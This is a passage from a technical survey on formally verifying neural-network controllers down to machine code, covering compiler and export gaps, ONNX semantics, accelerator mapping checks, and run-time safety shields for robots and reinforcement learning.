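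For a learned controller, RealCake's theorem would supply the first of the two facts needed at the outset, down to machine code, and the game-based method would supply the second. But RealCake's error analysis works reliably only on calculations without loops or conditional statements, and programmers usually write a ReLU unit as a conditional and a network layer as a loop. Unrolling can remove the loops, but a network with hundreds of ReLU units would still need an error analysis that can handle both cases of each unit.

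## Can the running code be shown to compute the verified network?

A rounding bound applies only if the program performs the same operations as the network and differs from it only in precision. This needs separate evidence, because a trained network passes through several programs before it reaches a processor. Each of these programs can replace some of the network's operations with others, and they rarely come with proofs.

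### From training to the processor

Most people train a network as a Python program in a framework such as PyTorch, then export it to a file, usually in the ONNX format. A compiler or runtime library reads the file and chooses instructions for the processor. The processor may pass the heaviest calculations to an accelerator, a chip built for a few operations such as matrix multiplication.

| Step | What can change |
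|---|---|
| Export to a file | Branches disappear, or input scaling gets left out |
| Reading the file | Two programs interpret the same operation differently |
| Compilation | Layers merge, sums change order, one algorithm replaces another |
| Running on an accelerator | Numbers have a different format, or data sit in the wrong place |

Suppose the robot's Python program includes an extra rule that stops the robot when it is within a metre of the wall. One common export method runs the program on a sample input and records the operations. If the sample distance is 50 metres, the rule never takes effect, so the exported file lacks it. *TorchLean* lists this loss of branches among the known faults of exporting.

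Network verifiers read the exported file, but the machine may run code derived from the original program. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that ONNX has no translation back to the original program, so a proof about the file does not automatically apply to the program. Compiling the controller from the same file that the verifier checked avoids this mismatch, although an export error can still degrade the controller's performance.

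The compiler may then rearrange the arithmetic. The robot's network first calculates x = (p − 50)/50 and then 50x + 50, and a compiler that merges consecutive linear steps can replace both with p, which is equivalent over the real numbers. In 16-bit arithmetic, the separate steps drove the robot past the wall from 2 centimetres away, while the merged version sets a speed of about 0.018 and the robot stops before the wall. Merging happens to help here, but a proof about the separate steps, even one that accounts for rounding, would cover a different program from the one that runs.

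Cordeiro and colleagues give a similar example in which a library may choose among four convolution algorithms, depending on the workload. All four give the same result in exact arithmetic but round differently, and the standard ONNX runtime offers no way to specify which one to use.

These differences are usually small. *Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4*, an online book about a project to prove training code correct, compares two independent compilers on a single training step. The resulting scores differed by about 0.0000002 for a simple digit classifier and by about 0.0001 for a convolutional one, where the compilers added long sums in different orders. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a larger difference between platforms, 2.9 per cent in accuracy, but it comes from repeating a whole training run, in which small differences can build up.

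### What does an ONNX file mean?

The ONNX specification defines the graph model, the data types and a list of built-in operators, but it does not define all the operators mathematically. In September 2024, Cordeiro and colleagues found that it described convolution in one sentence: "The convolution operator consumes an input tensor and a filter, and computes the output".

Convolution slides a short list of weights, the filter, along the input. At each position it multiplies the overlapping numbers and adds the products. With the input (1, 2, 3) and the filter (1, 10), there are two common versions:

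- keeping the filter as it is gives 1 + 20 = 21 and 2 + 30 = 32;
- reversing it first, as mathematics textbooks do, gives 10 + 2 = 12 and 20 + 3 = 23.

An experienced programmer would know that machine-learning libraries keep the filter as it is, but the quoted sentence fits both versions. For other details, the documentation refers readers to libraries such as NumPy and PyTorch, so the meaning of a file depends partly on how those libraries behave.

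This is a serious obstacle to a verified ONNX compiler. A preservation theorem compares the compiled program's behaviour with its source's, so stating one requires a definition of what the source does.

The SONNX (Safe ONNX) working group is writing a restricted version of ONNX for safety-critical systems. Critical Software, a member, lists Airbus, Thales and the French research organisations ONERA and CEA among the other members in its announcement *Dependable AI*. By 2026, the group's work had produced two accepted research papers, one on individual operators and one on whole graphs.

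The operator paper's code is in a public repository called *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. Each operator has a description in words, formulas and examples, followed by an abstract and a concrete formal definition in Why3, the program-verification tool that CAISAR is built on. For addition, the abstract definition gives each entry of the result as the sum of the matching entries of the inputs. The concrete definition is a program that works on arrays laid out as in C. A proof shows that the program computes the result given by the abstract definition, and Why3 then generates C code from the program.

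The repository covers only some of ONNX's operators, and its one complete model is a logistic regression, equivalent to a single layer. It compiles the generated C with GCC only to check the syntax. Critical Software proposes using the verified code as a reference for testing faster implementations. Such tests could expose many mistakes but would not prove the faster code correct.

Jenn still presented the group's results as initial in *SONNX*, a 2026 conference talk. SONNX therefore has formal definitions for part of the language, but no finished standard or verified compiler yet.

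### One graph, several kinds of arithmetic

TorchLean avoids the ambiguity of ONNX by defining networks inside the Lean theorem prover. A network becomes a graph in which every node has an operation, such as "multiply by this matrix" or "ReLU", and a fixed output shape. Lean has a mathematical definition of each operation, and evaluating the nodes in order gives the network's output.

Each kind of number gives a different reading of the robot's graph:

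| Numbers | Input | Output | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real numbers | 2 | 1.8 | Proofs about the ideal network |
| 32-bit floating point | 2 | The 32-bit result, close to 1.8 | Modelling the program that runs |
| Intervals | 0 to 10 | 0 to 9 | Bounding all outputs at once |

Because all three come from one graph, no export step can give the verifier a different network from the one Lean evaluates. The shapes also rule out some programming errors. For example, Lean rejects a definition in which a layer with 64 outputs feeds a layer that takes 39 inputs.

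The TorchLean paper is unusually clear about the limits of its guarantees. It distinguishes between theorems proved in Lean, results that a small program checks case by case, and assumptions about outside software and hardware.

| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Meaning of a graph | Defined in Lean |
| Calculation of gradients for training | Proved over the real numbers, given a correct rule for each operation |
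| Translation of a program into a graph | Proved for a limited class of programs |
| Rules for bounding outputs | Proved for some operations |
| Bounds supplied as certificates | Checked by a small program, with a proved core |
| Model of 32-bit arithmetic | Proved to match a simpler rounding model when all results are finite |
| Match between that model and real hardware | Assumed |
| Outside solvers such as α,β-CROWN | Outside the proofs, used only to supply certificates |

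The translation theorem covers programs that only compute a network's output, built from a fixed set of operations. For a program P with weights W, it states that

eval(translate(P, W), x) = eval(P, W, x) for every input x.

Here eval returns either an output or an explicit error, so the graph must also fail in the same way as the program. No such theorem exists yet for arbitrary TorchLean programs, and proving one would need a different technique. The translation also ends in the graph, whereas Leroy's ends in machine code. Lean can evaluate the graph, but the graph still has to be run on a processor.

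On a graphics processor, TorchLean calls fast routines written in C and CUDA, Nvidia's programming language. Lean cannot inspect these routines. Each has a written condition that its result must match the Lean definition for given shapes, number formats and orders of addition. TorchLean's developers test this condition instead of proving it.

One of the paper's theorems states that FlashAttention, a popular fast method for a common operation in language models, gives the same result as the ordinary method. In the paper's simplified listing, the proof is a single word because the Lean version of FlashAttention is defined as the ordinary method. The theorem is useful for reasoning about graphs. Although it is easy to misread as a result about GPU code, it does not show that any particular GPU program is correct.

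Precise arithmetic is also slow. In one controller-training experiment, a stage that took 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python took about 1,212 seconds with TorchLean's exact model of 32-bit arithmetic. Of 30 robustness properties of a digit classifier, TorchLean's own method proved six, while an outside program produced bounds strong enough to prove 13. Those 13 count as TorchLean results only after Lean has checked the bounds. The checks in this test used Lean's built-in 64-bit numbers, whose arithmetic its kernel cannot verify, so even the six results depend on more than the kernel.

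### From Lean to a compiler

*Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4* gets closer to the code that the processor runs. It represents each calculation as a Lean data structure with a proved meaning. A small printer turns that structure into StableHLO, a text format that machine-learning compilers accept, and the IREE compiler then produces code for the processor.

The proofs do not cover the printer, which turns the program's structure into StableHLO text. According to the book, StableHLO text has no formal semantics, so nobody can yet prove that it means the same as the structure. The project instead tests the compiled code against an independent calculation, and the two agreed to about one part in a million. Most of the theorems concern the gradients used in training, so they would not show that a finished controller is safe even if the IREE compiler were also verified.

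The project also proved a bound on rounding errors for a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 512 units. The bound permits an error of up to 5,100 in an output score, while the largest measured error was 0.000016. The bound is this loose because the proof must assume that every rounding error goes in the worst direction and every number is as large as possible, and the effects of these assumptions multiply from layer to layer. Teuber and colleagues obtained usable bounds for their controllers, but a valid theorem about a larger network can be too weak to use.

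### Validating machine-learning compilers

Proving all of IREE or a similar compiler correct would be a huge task, and its developers change it constantly. Translation validation looks more practical, because a checker only has to compare a program before and after each change the compiler makes to it.

In 2022, researchers published a tool that checks the changes a compiler makes to programs in MLIR, a toolkit used to build many machine-learning compilers. It turns the program before and after a change into logical formulas, then uses an SMT solver to search for an input on which the two versions disagree. If the solver proves that there is none, the change was correct for that program.

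Another approach is to prove the compiler's rewriting rules once. A typical rule splits a long sum into shorter ones:

In exact arithmetic, adding 64 products gives the same result as adding them in eight groups of eight and then summing the group totals: Σ wᵢxᵢ for i from 0 to 63 = Σ (Σ w₈ₖ₊ⱼ x₈ₖ₊ⱼ for j from 0 to 7) for k from 0 to 7.

The right-hand side adds eight groups of eight products, which suits a processor that handles eight numbers at a time. With 67 products, eight groups would miss the last three, so a general rule needs a condition on the length or an extra step for the remainder. The programmer cannot prove the rule correct without one of these. But these rules are equations about real numbers, so a compiler that applies them to floating-point sums also needs a bound on the rounding error.

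Both methods usually leave out the last step, the mapping from compiler to accelerator. Gaonkar, He and colleagues (2026) present Bolt, a system for verifying this step, in *Verification of Compiler-to-Accelerator Mappings for Machine Learning Accelerators*. They describe it as the first to verify such mappings, for accelerators that perform large operations, against a formal model of the hardware.

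### How Bolt checks an accelerator

A processor controls an accelerator by writing numbers to special memory addresses. To run a network layer, it sends several commands that set sizes and locations, then one that starts the calculation. A compiler uses a fixed rule, called a mapping, to replace a layer in the program with such a list of commands. A mistake in the mapping would affect every layer that uses it.

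The main example is a layer on FlexASR, an open-source accelerator. In the program, the layer is a short formula that multiplies inputs by weights, sums the products and adds a bias. In the hardware model, the same calculation takes 28 loops, many of them nested. Some do arithmetic, while others only move data between memories. Existing automatic tools could not handle this much nesting and rearrangement.

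Bolt makes the two sides comparable in three steps:

1. The user rewrites the formula so that its loops follow the order of the hardware's arithmetic loops.
2. For each matching pair of loops, the user states which entry in the program corresponds to which location in the hardware's memory.
3. Bolt combines both sides into one program that runs the matching loops together, and the solver Z3 checks that the correspondence holds throughout.

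If an accelerator multiplies 16 inputs at a time, for example, a user would split a sum of 64 products into four groups of 16. Z3 would then have to prove that if the two programs have equal partial sums before a group, they also do after it. This equality is an inductive invariant, like those used to prove a closed loop safe, but it relates two programs instead of a controller and a plant.

For the FlexASR layer, the first step took 29 rewrites and matched ten loops. The combined program had 29 loops, nested up to seven deep. Z3 verified a version with reduced sizes in 104 seconds. Gaonkar and colleagues report that they also verified the full model and several other mappings, on FlexASR and a second open-source accelerator.

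Each proof covers only particular sizes, because Z3 struggles when unknown sizes are multiplied together. This matters less for a controller than for a general compiler, since a finished controller has fixed layers. The work required of the user is a greater obstacle. Bolt generates the combined program and runs the solver automatically, but the user does most of the rewriting and matching.

Bolt's trusted base also includes its rewriting rules and its hardware model. An incorrect rule could make Bolt accept a faulty mapping, although other tools can check the rules. The hardware model describes the accelerator's operations, not its circuits, so the chip still has to match the model.

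Bolt's proof also does not show how far FlexASR's answer is from the exact network's answer. FlexASR has its own number formats, and Bolt treats FlexASR's additions and multiplications as unknown functions. The user's rewrites put the same unknown functions into the program, so the proof shows only that the program and FlexASR apply the same operations to the same data. A safety proof that allows a margin of error would therefore need a separate analysis of the number formats.

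### Checking the C code directly

A small controller may not need an accelerator or a machine-learning compiler. The drone's fastest network runs 500 times a second, and with 8,192 weights between its hidden layers this means about four million multiplications a second for those layers, which is modest for a modern processor. Engineers can write such a network as a table of weights and a few loops in C. The safe robot's whole network fits in one function:

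```
float speed(float p) {
    float x = (p - 50.0f) / 50.0f;
    float a = 50.0f * x + 50.0f;
    float b = 50.0f * x + 40.0f;
    if (a < 0.0f) a = 0.0f;
    if (b < 0.0f) b = 0.0f;
    return 0.9f * a - 0.9f * b;
}
```

ESBMC and CBMC, which verify ordinary software, can check code like this. They replace each loop with repeated copies of its body, translate the result into a logical formula about bits, and use a solver to search for an input that breaks a stated condition. A network's loops have fixed lengths, so the tool can copy them completely and the answer covers every input.

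The condition for the robot is speed(p) ≤ p for every floating-point p between 0 and 100. The network satisfies it in exact arithmetic, but the C function does not. At a distance of 2 millionths of a metre, the first subtraction rounds to a slightly larger distance, and the function returns about 3.4 millionths of a metre per second. A verifier that works with real numbers cannot find this fault. The version of the robot that aims for 0.25 metres per second less would pass, because that margin is much larger than the rounding error.

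Software verifiers thus account for rounding, the order of additions, array indexes and overflow, and need no trusted translation from ONNX, but they scale poorly. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant bits, so a single multiplication can expand into 24 × 24 = 576 one-bit products. For 8,192 weights, the total can reach 4.7 million, before any additions or rounding. Cordeiro and colleagues conclude that existing software verifiers are limited by the size and complexity of neural network code. They consider automated testing more effective at present, although it cannot prove that code is correct.

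If a software verifier proves such a condition for the C code, CompCert can extend the result to the assembly code, including the effects of rounding. Both tools would have to use the same semantics for C, and the software verifier would still have to be trusted.

The drone's fastest network uses tanh, a smooth function that C programs usually call a library to compute. Cordeiro and colleagues note that these libraries round differently, and CompCert's guarantee does not cover a library compiled with another compiler. A programmer could include the library's source code in the controller or replace tanh with flat pieces, but either choice changes the network that must be verified.

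### Is any chain complete?

None of the systems described so far has a continuous proof from a requirement on the plant, through a trained network, to machine code, though several cover large parts of that chain.

| Work | What the proofs connect | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Sirman and colleagues | Dosing requirement to network property | Marabou's answer is an axiom, and there is no proof about code |
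| Teuber and colleagues | Safe motion to a network with bounded errors | The analysis tools, the compiler and the chip |
| Becker and colleagues | Exact formula to machine code | The formula is not a trained network |
| *TorchLean* | Program to graph, and graph to output bounds | Arithmetic on the actual processor |
| Gaonkar and colleagues | Layer to accelerator commands | The rest of the compiler, rounding and the circuits |

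These proofs can be combined only if the conclusion of one matches the assumption of the next. Teuber and colleagues prove theorems in KeYmaera X about motion in continuous time, while Becker and colleagues prove theorems in HOL4 about lists of bytes. To combine these results, someone would have to restate one in the other's logic or trust an informal argument that they agree.

The chain may be easiest to complete for the hand-written robot formula v = 9.5 − 100/(p + 10), which already has a proved error margin and a form that suits RealCake. For a trained network, RealCake still has difficulty with ReLU units, and the chain would also need a checked certificate in place of the network verifier's unchecked result.

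### What aviation standards ask for

Aircraft makers need evidence acceptable to a regulator. The main standard for airborne software, DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe), requires developers to trace each requirement through the design to the code, and each piece of code back to a requirement. They must also test the compiled program against its requirements.

When a network is written in plain C, each loop is easy to trace to a layer. The weights are harder to trace to requirements, because training sets thousands of them together and no single weight corresponds to a particular requirement. Engineers can treat the trained network as the design and show that the code follows it, but they still need other evidence that the network meets the requirements.

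The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has adapted its process to this division. Engineers draw the traditional process as a V, with requirements and design down one side and tests up the other. EASA's version is a W, which adds checks on the trained model before implementation begins. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* announces the results of a research project that developed a practical version of this process. Jenn's basic condition for the step from model to code is that the implementation must preserve the model's intended semantics. An engineer who starts from an ONNX file therefore needs a definition of those semantics, which SONNX is meant to supply.

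A joint committee of the European standards body EUROCAE and its American counterpart SAE, formed in 2019, is writing a standard specifically for machine learning. EUROCAE calls it ED-324, and SAE calls it ARP6983. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025.

The publication date of ED-324 has slipped. A EUROCAE listing once gave a target of 31 December 2025, while SAE International & EUROCAE's *FAA AI/ML Technical Exchange Meeting* (2025) gave June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that June, still lists ED-324 as under development, so its requirements for turning a model into code are not final.

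The committee is also preparing a report on what ED-324 leaves out for controllers trained by reinforcement learning, the method used to train both the drone's network and the satellite's. EUROCAE lists the report as a draft due on 30 June 2027.

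## What can be certified if the network itself is not proved safe?

Most of the gaps in the chain from requirement to machine code come from the network. It is hard to verify, its file format lacks a complete definition, and the tools that compile it are unproved. An engineer can avoid these problems by putting a small proved program between the network and the motors. This program, known as a run-time monitor or shield, checks each action the network outputs. If an action fails the check, the program substitutes a fallback action already proved safe.

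### A checker for the robot

For the robot, the checker accepts a proposed speed v if p − v ≥ 0 and otherwise sets the speed to 0. Suppose that p ≥ 0 before a decision. If the checker accepts v, the next distance is p − v, which the check ensures is non-negative. If it rejects v, the robot stands still and the distance remains p. In both cases p ≥ 0 still holds after the step, so it is an inductive invariant and the robot never drives into the wall.

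This proof assumes nothing about where v came from, so it covers the networks with w = 0.9 and w = 1.1, a network with corrupted weights, and a random number generator. Retraining the network doesn't require a new proof. Rounding inside the network doesn't matter either, because the checker tests the number the network produced.

The checker's own code must still be written carefully. A faulty network might output "not a number" (NaN) instead of a speed v. Ordinary comparisons with NaN are false, so a program that accepts v only when p − v ≥ 0 would reject NaN and stop the robot. A program that rejects v only when p − v < 0 would pass NaN to the motors, even though the two tests are equivalent for real numbers.

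With the checker in place, the robot with w = 1.1 still moves from 50 metres to 39, 28, 17 and 6. At 6 metres the network outputs a speed of 6.6, and the checker stops the robot. The network then outputs the same speed every second, so the robot stays safely 6 metres from the wall but never gets any closer.

### From a proved model to a sandbox

*VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that turns a proved model of a plant into machine code for a checker like this. It is the monitor for physical systems that Myreen lists among CakeML's applications.

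Their main example is also a robot that must not hit an obstacle. Let d be the distance to the obstacle, V the robot's maximum speed and ε the longest time between decisions. The first step is to write a hybrid program and prove in KeYmaera X that d never falls below 0. Slightly rearranged, the program is

ctl: (?(d ≥ εV); v := *; ?(0 ≤ v ≤ V)) ∪ v := 0

env: t := 0; d′ = −v, t′ = 1 & t ≤ ε

The robot may always stop. It may choose any speed up to V if it has room to drive at V until the next decision. With V = 25 centimetres per second and ε = 0.22 seconds, it needs εV = 5.5 centimetres of room. Under the model, a robot 5 centimetres from the obstacle therefore may not drive even at 1 centimetre per second, although that would be harmless.

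In the second step, ModelPlex derives two checks from the model and its proof. The controller monitor tests the proposed speed v⁺. Its main condition is

(d ≥ εV and 0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V) or v⁺ = 0.

The plant monitor tests the next sensor reading. If d⁺ is the new distance and t⁺ the time since the last decision, it requires

0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε and d⁺ ≥ v(ε − t⁺).

The model predicts that the new distance d⁺ is exactly d − vt⁺, but a real sensor reading would almost never match that value. Bohrer and colleagues therefore check only what the safety proof needs, which is that there is enough room to keep driving until the latest possible time for the next decision. At 25 centimetres per second, if a reading is taken after 0.2 seconds and the next decision could be another 0.02 seconds away, the measured distance must be at least 25 × 0.02 = 0.5 centimetres.

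The two monitors and a fallback form a program called a sandbox, which repeats these steps:

1. Ask the untrusted controller for an action.
2. Apply the controller monitor, and use the fallback if the action fails.
3. Send the chosen action to the motors.
4. Read the sensors.
5. Apply the plant monitor, and leave the loop with an alarm if the reading fails.

The safety proof for the sandbox combines three facts. The model allows every action that passes the controller monitor. Every reading that passes the plant monitor preserves the invariant. The fallback passes the controller monitor whenever the invariant holds.

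### From real numbers to machine code

The sandbox still uses real numbers, so the third step replaces each of them with an interval between two 32-bit integers. If a result is too large for 32 bits, it becomes infinity instead of a wrong number. A comparison can now give "true", "false" or "unknown". If the distance is known only to be between 5.4 and 5.6 centimetres, the test d ≥ 5.5 gives "unknown", and the sandbox uses the fallback. A proof in Isabelle/HOL shows that whenever the interval calculation answers "true" or "false", the exact calculation gives the same answer.

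VeriPhy then uses a CakeML program that is proved in HOL4 to carry out the sandbox's steps correctly. CakeML's verified compiler translates the program into machine code. The user has to supply the six functions that connect the program to the outside world, including ones that read the sensors, call the untrusted controller and set the motors.

This result relies on three theorem provers, and a theorem proved in one can't automatically be used in another. To connect them, Bohrer and colleagues wrote a program that rechecks proofs from KeYmaera X, and they proved its method correct in Isabelle/HOL. The program rechecks the robot's proof in 6.5 seconds. This links KeYmaera X to HOL4. A link of this kind is missing between the work of Teuber and colleagues and that of Becker and colleagues.

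### The end-to-end theorem

The final theorem assumes that:

- somebody has proved the model safe with an inductive invariant;
- the first sensor readings satisfy the model's starting condition;
- the functions for sensors, motors and outside control behave as specified;
- the plant monitor never fails;
- the program does not run out of memory;
- a request to stop eventually arrives.

Under these assumptions, the real state is safe when the machine code stops, no matter how many rounds run before the stop request arrives. For this robot, safe means d ≥ 0.

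None of the assumptions requires the controller to make good decisions, but it can still cause problems in other ways. The trusted base includes CakeML's usual assumptions about the processor and the following parts.

| Trusted part | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Cores of HOL4 and Isabelle/HOL, about 12,000 lines | A prover accepts a false proof |
| Definitions copied from Isabelle/HOL to HOL4, partly by hand | The two versions differ |
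| Parser for KeYmaera X proofs | The checker reads a different proof |
| Solver for real arithmetic | The proof relies on a false inequality |
| Sensor and motor code | The program's numbers do not match the world |
| Memory isolation | The controller overwrites the checker's data |

Memory isolation is important for a learned controller because the libraries that run networks are large, unproved programs. Timing also matters because the sandbox waits for the controller's output, so a controller that never produced one would block the checker too. If the output is late, the plant monitor can detect the delay only afterwards.

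Despite these limits, a checker is the clearest use of verified compilation with a learned controller. Its source is a short program with a precise meaning and an existing safety proof, which the compiler's theorem extends directly to the machine code. For a trained network, somebody would have to find a property and prove it before the theorem could be used this way. The network can run on a graphics processor with unverified libraries, because the proved checker treats the network's output as untrusted input.

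CopilotVerifier, discussed earlier, applies translation validation to the same kind of component.

### The robot experiments

Bohrer and colleagues tested their sandbox on a GoPiGo3, a small robot with a laser distance sensor. Each round of sensing and control took 180 to 220 milliseconds, mostly because the sensor's software was slow. The robot started 75 centimetres from an obstacle and drove towards it at 10, 15, 20 or 25 centimetres per second.

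The tests used two simple controllers, neither of them a trained network. The first stopped when necessary and never triggered the fallback. The second switched to maximum speed near the obstacle, and the controller monitor overrode it. The robot engaged its fallback about 4.6 centimetres from the obstacle and stopped about 2.6 centimetres away. It also stopped in time when the obstacle moved towards it. These results suggest that the checker is fast enough for a slow robot and does not stop it unreasonably early.

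In simulation, large sensor disturbances and hostile obstacles triggered the plant monitor. The paper's text reports that emergency stopping then kept the robot safe, but a figure caption describes collisions caused by the environment. In either case, the theorem gives no guarantee after the plant monitor fails.

### Acting early enough

A fallback is useless if the checker triggers it only after a crash has become unavoidable. For the earlier robot with momentum, a checker that predicted only one second ahead would trigger the fallback too late.

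The checker can therefore accept a speed only if the robot will still have enough room to brake to a halt afterwards. Stopping from 8 metres per second takes 12 metres. At 20 metres from the wall, the checker can accept another second at that speed, because that leaves exactly 12 metres. At 19 metres, it has to reject the proposal and brake. As long as the robot starts with enough room to stop, this rule ensures that it can always brake before hitting the wall.

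In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues automatically compute a shield, a set of rules that restricts the controller's actions. They start with a safety specification and a coarse model of the environment, both with a finite number of states, and treat control as a game in which the system chooses actions and the environment chooses what happens. An algorithm finds every state from which the system can stay safe whatever the environment does. The shield permits only actions that keep the system in those states.

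One example is a 100-litre water tank that must not overflow. Opening a valve lets in up to 2 litres per second, and the valve must then stay open for at least three seconds. If no water leaves the tank, up to 6 litres can enter before the valve can close. The shield therefore prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the coarse model could make that action lead to a violation. However, the method has to represent continuous motion with a finite number of states, which can lose precision and becomes impractical with many variables. Their proof covers the shield as an abstract state machine, whereas VeriPhy's theorem extends to machine code.

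For some plants, finding a fallback is harder than calculating when to use it. An aircraft in flight cannot stop as a ground robot can, so its designers have to prove that some other manoeuvre is safe.

### Learning behind a checker

A checker can protect a machine while its controller is still learning. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes two ways to use ModelPlex monitors with reinforcement learning. Engineers can train the controller normally and add monitors when they deploy it, or they can use the monitors throughout training.

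Fulton and Platzer took the second approach in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018). Their learner chooses only from actions that pass the controller monitor. They proved that if the model of the environment is accurate, every state reached during learning is safe. They used a simple learning method to train controllers for a simulated car that follows another, then tested the controllers from 12,848 starting states.

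| Outcome after 100,000 training steps | With monitors | Without monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 0 | 10,492 |
| Falls too far behind | 12,375 | 2,284 |
| Follows steadily | 473 | 72 |

The monitors prevented every crash, but the controller followed the car ahead steadily from fewer than 4 per cent of the starting states. According to the paper's text, monitoring also reduced the number of cases in which the car fell behind, but the paper's table shows more than five times as many with monitoring. The model allows the car to drop back at any time, which is always safe but defeats the purpose of cruise control. The experiment supports the safety theorem but is weak evidence that monitored learning produces useful controllers.

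When a shield replaces an action during training, the learner still needs a score for the action it proposed. Alshiekh and colleagues consider penalizing that action or giving it the reward earned by the replacement. Either way, the final controller may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield has to remain in place after training.

### When the model is wrong

A plant monitor can detect a faulty model only after the machine has moved. Suppose the robot is 10 metres from the wall and the simple checker accepts the network's proposed speed of 9. If the floor slopes and the robot travels 10.5 metres, it hits the wall before the next reading.

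Fulton and Platzer tested their method in an environment that violated its model. A disturbance changed the relative position of the cars by 2 units with a probability of 5 per cent. After 100,000 training steps, the controller trained with monitors crashed from 5 starting states, while the one trained without them crashed from 10,561. This is encouraging, but the safety theorem does not cover these runs. Once the model fails, their learner may take any action, whereas VeriPhy's sandbox leaves the loop and raises an alarm.

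Another response is to plan for several possible environments. In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Fulton and Platzer start with a set of proved models and allow only actions that are safe under all of them. The learner discards a model when an observation contradicts it.

The robot might move at the commanded speed under one model and 20 per cent faster under another. At 6 metres from the wall, the checker initially allows speeds up to 5, because 6 − 1.2 × 5 = 0. If the robot's motion rules out the faster model, the limit rises to 6. Fulton and Platzer prove that this method is safe as long as one of the original models is accurate. In their cruise-control simulation, it had no crashes over 1,000 training episodes, while their 2018 method had 204. They translated the monitors into Python by hand, so no compiler theorem covered the code they ran. They point out that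 a verified compilation pipeline could remove this uncertainty.

### Learning the model's limits

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the list of models with unknown quantities that the machine measures as it operates. An expert proves a controller safe for any values within certain bounds. As measurements narrow those bounds, the shield permits more actions.

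One example is a train on a track whose slope is unknown. A train moving at speed v needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, where b is its effective braking rate. If its brakes provide 1 metre per second squared on level track, but a downhill slope might reduce this by as much as 0.5, the shield has to allow 400 metres for braking at 20 metres per second. If measurements show that the slope reduces braking by at most 0.1, the shield only has to allow about 222 metres.

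Because the measurements are noisy, a calculated bound could be wrong. Feng and colleagues limit the total probability of such errors to a safety budget, ε, and each calculation uses part of it. They prove that a whole run is safe with probability at least 1 − ε. The learner can choose when to use the budget and which measurements to combine, but it must choose without seeing their values. Otherwise it could select the most favourable ones, which would invalidate the statistics.

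Their experiments compare this adaptive shield with no shield and with a fixed shield that does not use measurements. The first three columns of results show average reward, where higher is better.

| Task | No shield | Adaptive shield | Fixed shield | Training crashes without a shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 111 |
| Train, irregular tracks and little noise | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 103 |
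| Train, regular tracks and more noise | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987 |

Neither kind of shield allowed a crash in training or testing. The fixed shield lowered the reward considerably in every task, and under it the robot looking for a bridge could not learn to cross the river. With the adaptive shield, the reward was at most 1.3 points below the reward without one. Much of the lost reward in these tasks therefore came from uncertainty about the environment rather than from checking actions itself.

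Shielding added at most 15 per cent to training time. Of the 32 statements that needed proof, 27 were proved automatically or nearly so. The other five needed expert work, but Feng and colleagues estimate that an experienced KeYmaera X user could prove each in under an hour.

The guarantee still depends on assumptions about the environment. For the train, an expert has to supply a limit on how quickly the slope can change and a correct description of the sensor noise. A sudden steep drop in the track could exceed that limit, and the stated probability would no longer apply.

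### What the sensors miss

A checker that receives the wrong distance can approve a dangerous action. VeriPhy's theorem assumes that sensor readings match the true state exactly, but the GoPiGo3 robot's distance readings could be wrong by up to 3 centimetres, and its sensor detected obstacles only about 94 per cent of the time.

The plant monitor doesn't solve this problem. It requires the new distance to be large enough, so a reading that is much too large passes. If the sensor misses a nearby obstacle and reports 200 centimetres, both monitors pass and the robot may drive at full speed. A stricter plant monitor could reject such a jump, but ordinary noise would also trigger more false alarms.

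Sensor errors are easier to handle when their size has a known limit. A checker can subtract 3 centimetres from every reading before it decides, and Bohrer and colleagues left a safety margin of about that size in their experiments. VeriPhy's intervals could in principle represent the same uncertainty, although its published theorem uses exact readings. The game-based method of Teuber and colleagues also covers sensor errors with a known limit. The error from a missed obstacle has no such limit, so the designers need another sensor or other evidence that the path is clear.

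## Can controllers be trained in a form that is easier to certify?

The run-time checker kept the robot with w = 1.1 from hitting the wall, but left it stuck 6 metres away because the controller itself was still faulty. Engineers can instead train a controller whose semantics are finite and exact, so that the object they verify is the object that runs. For the robot, such a controller could be a table:

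| Distance p | Speed | Next distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 up to 1 | 0 | 0 up to 1 |
| 1 up to 2 | 1 | 0 up to 1 |
| 2 up to 3 | 2 | 0 up to 1 |
| … | … | … |
| 8 up to 9 | 8 | 0 up to 1 |
| 9 or more | 9 | 0 or more |

In every row the speed equals the shortest distance in that row, so v ≤ p and the robot never drives into the wall. A person can check all ten rows by hand. The program only compares p with whole numbers and copies a stored speed, so there is no rounding error to bound. Sensor errors can still cause a crash, for example when the sensor reads 3 metres but the true distance is 2.99 metres.

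The table makes the robot less precise. The robot starts 50.7 metres from the wall, passes through 41.7, 32.7, 23.7, 14.7 and 5.7 metres, then stops at 0.7. Rows 10 centimetres wide would bring it within 10 centimetres of the wall, but the table would need 91 rows.

### Decision trees and programs

A decision tree checks a series of conditions such as "p is at least 5" and ends in an action. Nine conditions are enough to represent the robot's table. Trees are easy to verify but hard to train directly, so *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) trains a network first and then fits a tree to imitate it. The method, VIPER, fits a tree to the network's actions, lets the tree control the system, and records what the network would have done in the states that the tree reached. It adds these actions to the data and fits a new tree. It also gives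 more weight to states where a bad action would do more harm, which for the robot would be those close to the wall.

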